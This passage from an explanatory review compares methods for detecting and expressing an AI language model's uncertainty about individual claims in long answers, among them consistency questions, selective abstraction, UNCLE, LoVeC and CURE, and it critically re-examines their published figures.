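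Fresh questions did better at predicting the accuracy of whole biographies. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores in each biography. For one variant, these averages correlated with factual precision at 0.36 to 0.61, depending on the model, and at about 0.5 on average. That average is close to KEEN's 0.6, though KEEN was tested on different models. The best variant based on new full texts averaged 0.67.

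### Errors that fresh questions miss

Disagreement between answers reveals only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Farquhar and colleagues call these "confabulations" and say that their method is not designed for mistakes a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. If each fresh answer has a 90% chance of repeating a false claim, all three answers to a question will repeat it 73% of the time, and the semantic entropy will be zero. If the chance is 50%, all three will repeat it only 13% of the time.

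The method also produces false alarms when a model gets a fact right in a biography but wrong when asked alone. In the earlier example based on SLAQ, comparing the two answers would wrongly flag 9 of the 38 correct claims, or about 24%. Of the 62 errors, it would expose the 16 that the model got right when asked alone, but it would catch the other 46 only where the two wrong answers differ. (This assumes that the model stated something false each time and did not simply omit the fact.)

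Asking more questions about a claim can reduce the effect of a badly worded one, but it doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong fact. Catching that error requires an outside source, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest combining their questions with a search engine. The questions would then serve to check facts and would no longer test how well the model can predict its own accuracy.

### Making doubtful claims less specific

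Once each claim has a score, a system can delete the doubtful ones, but this also removes correct information. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose replacing doubtful claims with vaguer versions, which they call selective abstraction. For the invented prize, "in 1955" might become "in the 1950s", then "in the mid-twentieth century", and finally be deleted. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, then has the model rewrite the text.

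The confidence scores come from asking the model to rate a list of its own claims, without asking it new questions about them. In the researchers' tests, this worked better than P(True) or scores based on word probabilities. Such ratings are still far from perfect. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found that models are less well calibrated on the individual claims in long answers.

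A vaguer claim is more likely to be true simply because it says less, so a fair test has to count the lost information. Goren and colleagues estimate the information in a claim from how many entities it fits:

information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of entities of that type)

They used counts from the database Wikidata to give "born in London" a score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. They then compared the error rates of selective abstraction and deletion on five models, at different amounts of retained information. Averaged over those amounts, GPT-5.2's error rate on biographies was 7.5% with selective abstraction and 11.6% with deletion, a reduction of 36%. Across all five models, the average reduction was 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact.

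Much of this benefit doesn't require the full procedure. When the researchers told the models to revise each low-confidence claim without specifying how, selective abstraction's advantage shrank to 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact. At the same level of retained information, Chain-of-Verification's error rate was 16 points higher on biographies and 21 points higher on LongFact, though the gap on biographies was under 1 point for one model, gpt-oss-120b.

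The researchers also showed how to choose the confidence threshold for a target error rate. They graded long answers to 30% of the prompts, picked a threshold from the results, and found that the error rate on the remaining prompts was close to the target. Choosing the threshold this way still requires some graded long answers. Selective abstraction also can't correct a false claim that the model is highly confident in, because it leaves such claims unchanged.

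### Cost and timing

The number of extra model calls grows with the number of claims. Bouchard and colleagues use one call to write a question for each claim and six to answer it, so a text with 25 claims takes 175 calls, plus one to split the text into claims. Checking the claims against ten new full texts takes 11 calls, although each of those texts is much longer than an answer. Farquhar and colleagues' settings require 20 calls per claim, or about 1,200 for a biography with 60 claims, which is roughly the average that Tu and colleagues found for GPT-4. A developer can run many of the short calls at once, which saves time but doesn't reduce the computation.

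All of these methods need a finished draft because the questions depend on what the model wrote, so they cannot replace a pre-generation score for deciding whether to search for sources or decline a request. A developer could prepare standard questions in advance, such as ones about a person's birthplace or profession, and average their P(IK) scores. This average would resemble KEEN's training target and have the same limitations.

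The two kinds of score could be combined by using a pre-generation score to select the biographies that most need checking. If one in five were selected, the average number of calls per biography in the 25-claim example would fall from 176 to about 35, but any errors in the other four would go unchecked.

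## Learning to express doubt from short questions

The predictors described so far give a developer a number, but a model can also express doubt in the answer itself, by writing "I am not sure when" in place of a date. This acts as a yes-or-no predictor for each fact, so it could in principle show readers which parts of a biography to distrust. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to express doubt on short questions also does so in paragraphs. After training on short questions, Llama 3 8B expressed doubt about 39% of the facts it didn't know when asked short questions, but only 13% in long answers. Training on long answers did carry over to short questions, though much of the apparent gain came from the model being more cautious overall.

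### Measuring expressed doubt

UNCLE contains 3,932 requests, each for a paragraph about one of 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects or diseases. Each request lists the facts to include, and each fact has its own short question, for a total of over 20,000 questions. For example, one request about the film *V for Vendetta* lists its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. For both paragraphs and short questions, the prompt includes an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model is unsure of. GPT-4o then compares the answers with Wikidata and marks each fact as correct, wrong or uncertain. A fact that the paragraph leaves out counts as wrong.

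A fact is unknown to a model if the model gives no correct answer in five tries. Otherwise it is known. Two measures matter most here:

- the share of unknown facts that the model marks as uncertain
- the share of known facts that it states correctly

A model that marked every fact as uncertain would score 100% on unknown facts and zero on known ones, so neither score means much alone. Yang and colleagues also report a combined score, the share of all facts that the model either knows and states correctly or doesn't know and marks as uncertain. These scores imply that about 38% of the facts were unknown to Llama and 42% to Mistral 7B.

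The labels are rough. A fact that a model gets right one time in five still has a 33% chance of counting as unknown (0.8⁵). Some reference answers are also too narrow. The only answer listed for the distribution format of *V for Vendetta* is "video on demand", so a model that answered "DVD" every time could appear not to know it.

### Short-only and long-only training

Yang and colleagues trained each version of a model on 40,000 example answers to imitate, then on 20,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

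For short-only training, the model answered each TriviaQA question ten times. If all ten answers were right, the better answer in the training pair was the correct one. If any were wrong, the better answer stated that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. Long-only training followed *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which makes the better answer by splitting a long answer into claims, checking them, and rewriting the false ones as expressions of doubt. The worse answer expressed doubt about the true claims and asserted the false ones. A mixed version used 70% long examples.

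The table gives the results for Llama. Its last column is an estimate based on the other published figures.

| Answers | Training | Unknown facts marked uncertain | Known facts stated correctly | Known facts marked uncertain (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | none | 1.1% | 81.6% | 1% |
| Long | short only | 13.4% | 73.7% | 9% |
| Long | mixed | 34.2% | 65.7% | 17% |
| Long | long only | 40.7% | 57.6% | 17% |
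| Short | none | 2.4% | 89.2% | 2% |
| Short | short only | 38.6% | 79.5% | 14% |
| Short | mixed | 38.1% | 79.4% | 15% |
| Short | long only | 71.3% | 61.0% | 36% |

The estimate uses the share of the model's doubts that concern unknown facts. If u is the share of all facts that are unknown, h the share of unknown facts marked uncertain, and q the share of doubts that concern unknown facts, then

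known facts marked uncertain = h × u × (1 − q) ÷ [q × (1 − u)]

For long answers after long-only training, h is 40.7%, u is about 38.5% and q is 59.6%, which gives 17%.

Obeso and colleagues found the same asymmetry in probes. Those trained on long answers carried over to trivia better than those trained on trivia carried over to long answers. Prompting produced a similar contrast between short questions and long answers. Given a prompt with ten worked examples of expressing doubt, a Llama model without further training marked 86.2% of unknown facts as uncertain on short questions, but stated only 23.4% of known facts correctly. In long answers, the same approach led it to mark only 12.5% of unknown facts as uncertain.

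### How much of the gain is caution

If a model expressed doubt at random, about 38% of its doubts would fall on unknown facts. In long answers, the share was 48.4% after short-only training and 59.6% after long-only training. The long-only model expressed doubt about more than twice as many facts, roughly 26% compared with 11%, but greater caution alone can't explain why a larger share of its doubts fell on unknown facts.

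For every 100 facts in long answers, the long-only model marked about 10.5 more unknown facts as uncertain than the short-only model did, but stated about 9.9 fewer known facts correctly. Its combined score was therefore only slightly higher (51.1% compared with 50.5%) and close to the untrained model's 50.7%. Mixed training scored highest, at 53.6%.

The long-only model expressed doubt on only about half of the known facts it lost, and it got the rest wrong or left them out. Partly for this reason, the accuracy of what it did not mark as uncertain fell from 58.0% before training to 51.5% after. On short questions, though, the same accuracy rose from 63.3% to 79.3%.

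On short questions, more of the gain came from Llama expressing doubt more often. Long-only training nearly doubled the share of unknown facts that Llama marked, from 38.6% to 71.3%, but the share of its doubts that were about unknown facts fell from 62.6% to 55.0%. The combined score rose only slightly, from 63.7% to 65.0%. Short-only training had already achieved most of the benefit on short questions, with far fewer doubts about facts Llama knew.

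### Mistral and the disagreement between formats

Mistral 7B shows the same pattern in long answers, but one of its published figures is probably wrong.

| Training | Long answers: unknown marked uncertain | Long answers: known stated correctly | Short answers: unknown marked uncertain | Short answers: known stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 78.9% | 3.5% | 89.7% |
| Short only | 10.8% (probably about 1.5%) | 79.5% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
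| Mixed | 43.1% | 61.2% | 28.1% | 81.9% |
| Long only | 37.8% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 62.7% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues report that Mistral, after short-only training, expressed doubt about just 0.6% of all facts in its long answers. Even if all of those facts were unknown, they would make up only 1.4% of the unknown facts. Mistral's combined score of 47.0% also fits a rate of about 1.5%, whereas a rate of 10.8% would have given a score near 51%. Short-only training therefore seems to have had almost no effect on Mistral's long answers.

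On short questions, Mistral's combined score was 64.1% after short-only training, 60.8% after long-only training and 53.8% without training. These scores support the paper's conclusion that long-only training helps on short questions compared with no training, but not that long examples are the better choice for a system that will only answer short questions. By the combined score, mixed training was the best of the three on long answers and the worst on short ones for both models, although the paper describes it as falling between the other two on both formats.

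UNCLE's pairing also shows how often a model expresses doubt about a fact in only one of the two formats, the short answer or the paragraph. Before training, this happened for about 8% of facts with Llama and 15% with Mistral. These rates are lower than SLAQ's for correctness, which differs between short and long answers on a quarter of facts. They are low mainly because untrained models rarely express doubt. Llama expressed none in either format for 92% of the facts. In most of Mistral's mismatches, the short answer expressed doubt and the paragraph did not, though the paper's discussion reverses the two formats when describing this category. Mistral's 15% may be too high, because the model's other results allow for doubt about at most 7% or 8% of facts on short questions.

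Training made Llama more willing to express doubt but did not make it consistent between short and long answers. The published figures for disagreement between the two formats after training are not usable because they conflict with other results in the paper. According to the paper, Llama expressed doubt in both formats about 40% of facts after short-only training. But in long answers it expressed doubt about only 13.4% of unknown facts, which is about 5% of all facts. Even if it had also doubted every known fact that it failed to state correctly, the total would be 21%. The minimum disagreement can instead be estimated from how often each version expressed doubt. The short-only model doubted about 24% of facts on short questions and 11% in long answers, so the formats must have differed on at least 13%. For the long-only model, the shares were about 50% and 26%, so the minimum is 24%.

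### Why the short lessons may not carry over

Yang and colleagues suggest that long-form training teaches a model to handle several uncertain points at once, which then makes a single question easy. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, similarly suggests that models judge their own short answers well because each question gives them only one fact to be unsure about.

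The training answers probably matter too. A model trained on short questions learns to refuse a whole question. In a paragraph that covers six facts, it might need to state four and express doubt about two, but it has no training examples of doing that.

The two kinds of training also differed in ways other than length. The short examples taught the model to refuse if any of ten attempts was wrong, but UNCLE counts a fact as known if one attempt in five is right. A fact that the model gets right nine times in ten would usually lead to a refusal in training and almost always count as known in the test. The long examples used checked claims, and some of them came from biographies, which are also one of UNCLE's five subjects. With equal numbers of examples, the long-only model also had more claims to learn from, as in Obeso and colleagues' comparison. A fairer test would convert the same facts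 into both formats and use one rule for what counts as unknown.

Another possibility is that training changes a model's style more than its use of its knowledge. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction in a model's activations controls how much doubt its wording expresses, and that this expressed doubt correlates only moderately with the model's semantic uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' wording largely fails to reflect their own uncertainty. If short-only training mostly adjusts the wording of replies to questions, there is little reason to expect it to affect paragraphs.

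### Using short questions to grade paragraphs

Short questions can still help to train long-form doubt if the model writes paragraphs during the training. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, did this with Llama 2 7B before UNCLE existed. They took a question and its answer from an ordinary question-answering dataset, turned the question into a request for a paragraph, and had the model write it. A second model, standing in for a human reader, then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward was

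reward = log(probability that the reader gives to the correct answer)

Suppose the question is which military school Napoleon attended as a boy, and the model writes that it was probably Brienne. If the reader then assigns Brienne a probability of 70%, the reward is −0.36. If the model instead confidently names another school and the reader assigns Brienne only 2%, the reward is −3.9. The model's average reward is highest when its wording leads the reader to the right probabilities.

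The model needed some ability to express doubt before Band and colleagues could use the reward. They had it write many paragraphs in reply to each request, and another model summarized these into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They then fine-tuned Llama on the summaries.

The resulting model was much better calibrated than models fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. Its calibration also improved on biographies, which were not part of the training. UNCLE's short-only training also started from short questions, but its effect did not carry over to paragraphs. This suggests that what the model writes during training matters more than where the answers come from, although the two studies also used different models and training methods. One question tests only a small part of a paragraph, so the reward gives no direct feedback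 on the other claims.

### A confidence score for each sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, because expressions such as "I believe" are hard for a program to use. In an answer about stiff person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, a trained model gave a score of 2 to its false statement that doctors usually treat the condition with antibiotics. It gave correct sentences in the same answer scores of 7 to 9.

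One version of the training rewards each sentence according to

f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

where f is the sentence's checked accuracy and c is the model's confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a completely false sentence, a confidence of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a confidence of 0.9 costs 2.3, so the model has a strong reason to avoid confident errors. The other version uses pairs of identical texts, one with accurate scores and one with random scores, and trains the model to prefer the accurate ones.

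The training requests were for paragraphs about subjects that people had raised with chatbots. For the table, the models scored fixed biographies sentence by sentence. The last column gives the AUROC on TriviaQA, which tests transfer from long answers to short ones. All results are for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Biographies, calibration error | Biographies, rank correlation with accuracy | TriviaQA, AUROC |
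|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for a score | 0.253 | 0.108 | 0.500 |
| P(True) | 0.286 | 0.173 | 0.601 |
| Agreement with resampled answers | 0.265 | 0.588 | 0.734 |
| LUQ, a resampling method for long text | 0.295 | 0.638 | not tested |
| LoVeC, imitation only | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.563 |
| LoVeC, reward | 0.042 | 0.647 | 0.692 |
| LoVeC, pairs | 0.073 | 0.656 | 0.712 |
| Rewarding Doubt, trained on TriviaQA | not tested | not tested | 0.859 |

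On biographies, LoVeC's main advantage over LUQ is that its scores are close to the true rates of accuracy. It ranks sentences only slightly better, but it is about 20 times faster because it needs no extra texts. Averaging the two methods' scores raised the rank correlation to about 0.73, so they seem to detect partly different errors.

Training on long answers again transferred to short questions, since AUROC on trivia rose from 0.50 to about 0.70 without any trivia in the training data. Zhang and colleagues describe this as close to Rewarding Doubt's AUROC, but the gap of about 0.15 is large. The comparison favors Rewarding Doubt, which was trained on 174,000 trivia questions, while LoVeC was trained on about 5,600 long examples. Zhang and colleagues did not test Rewarding Doubt on long answers, which would have shown whether a confidence score learned from short questions transfers any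 better than the refusals in UNCLE.

LoVeC's scores may partly reflect how well the model knows a subject overall. Averaged over a biography, the scores had a rank correlation of about 0.78 with the biography's accuracy, higher than for single sentences. On another set of texts, hiding the scores of earlier sentences reduced the correlation from 0.57 to 0.43 for the reward version and from 0.60 to 0.52 for the pairs version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier scores give the model a reference point. The model may also be reusing an overall estimate of its knowledge. Calculating the correlation separately within each biography would distinguish between these explanations.

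A score can also be badly wrong. In an answer about the Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the model gave an 8 to the false claim that the ruling handed the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisors. The answer's last sentence correctly assigned this role to the trial judge. A low score also doesn't identify which part of a sentence is wrong. Training hardly changed accuracy, which rose from 72% to 73% or 74%, so LoVeC labels errors but leaves them in the text.

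### A confidence score for each claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* introduces CURE, a method in which the model first reasons about the request and lists the claims it might make, giving each a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, it might give 0.3 to a date it can't confirm. The system then drops every claim below 0.8, and the model writes its answer from the rest.

Training for calibration and accuracy together did not work well. As the model made fewer false claims, it could easily default to high confidence, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. CURE therefore trains for them in separate stages. The calibration stage compares two versions of the same claims that differ in their confidence scores and the reasoning behind those scores. A later stage rewards correct claims regardless of confidence.

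| Llama 3.1 8B | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, AUROC | LongFact, accuracy | LongFact, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, using word probabilities | 45.7% | 0.691 | 74.5% | 0.591 |
| After imitation training | 51.5% | 0.620 | 85.1% | 0.655 |
| After calibration training | 64.7% | 0.688 | 89.8% | 0.656 |
| After accuracy training | 65.9% | 0.676 | 90.2% | 0.669 |

Accuracy on biographies rose by 20 points, a relative increase of 44%. (The paper's headline figure of 39.9% compares CURE with another trained model, which scored 47.1%.) But CURE's confidence scores were no better than the untrained model's word probabilities at separating true claims from false ones, as measured by AUROC, and their calibration error was higher (0.189 compared with 0.124). The paper attributes the untrained model's good calibration to uniformly low confidence on a task where it is often wrong. That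 could explain the low calibration error but not the AUROC, which would be 0.5 if every claim had the same score. If the AUROC covers only the claims CURE kept, the comparison may be unfair to CURE, because the most obvious errors would already be gone. With Qwen3 4B, CURE did improve the AUROC on biographies, from 0.513 to 0.672.

CURE's four test sets all ask for long answers, so its results leave open whether claim-level training also helps on short questions.
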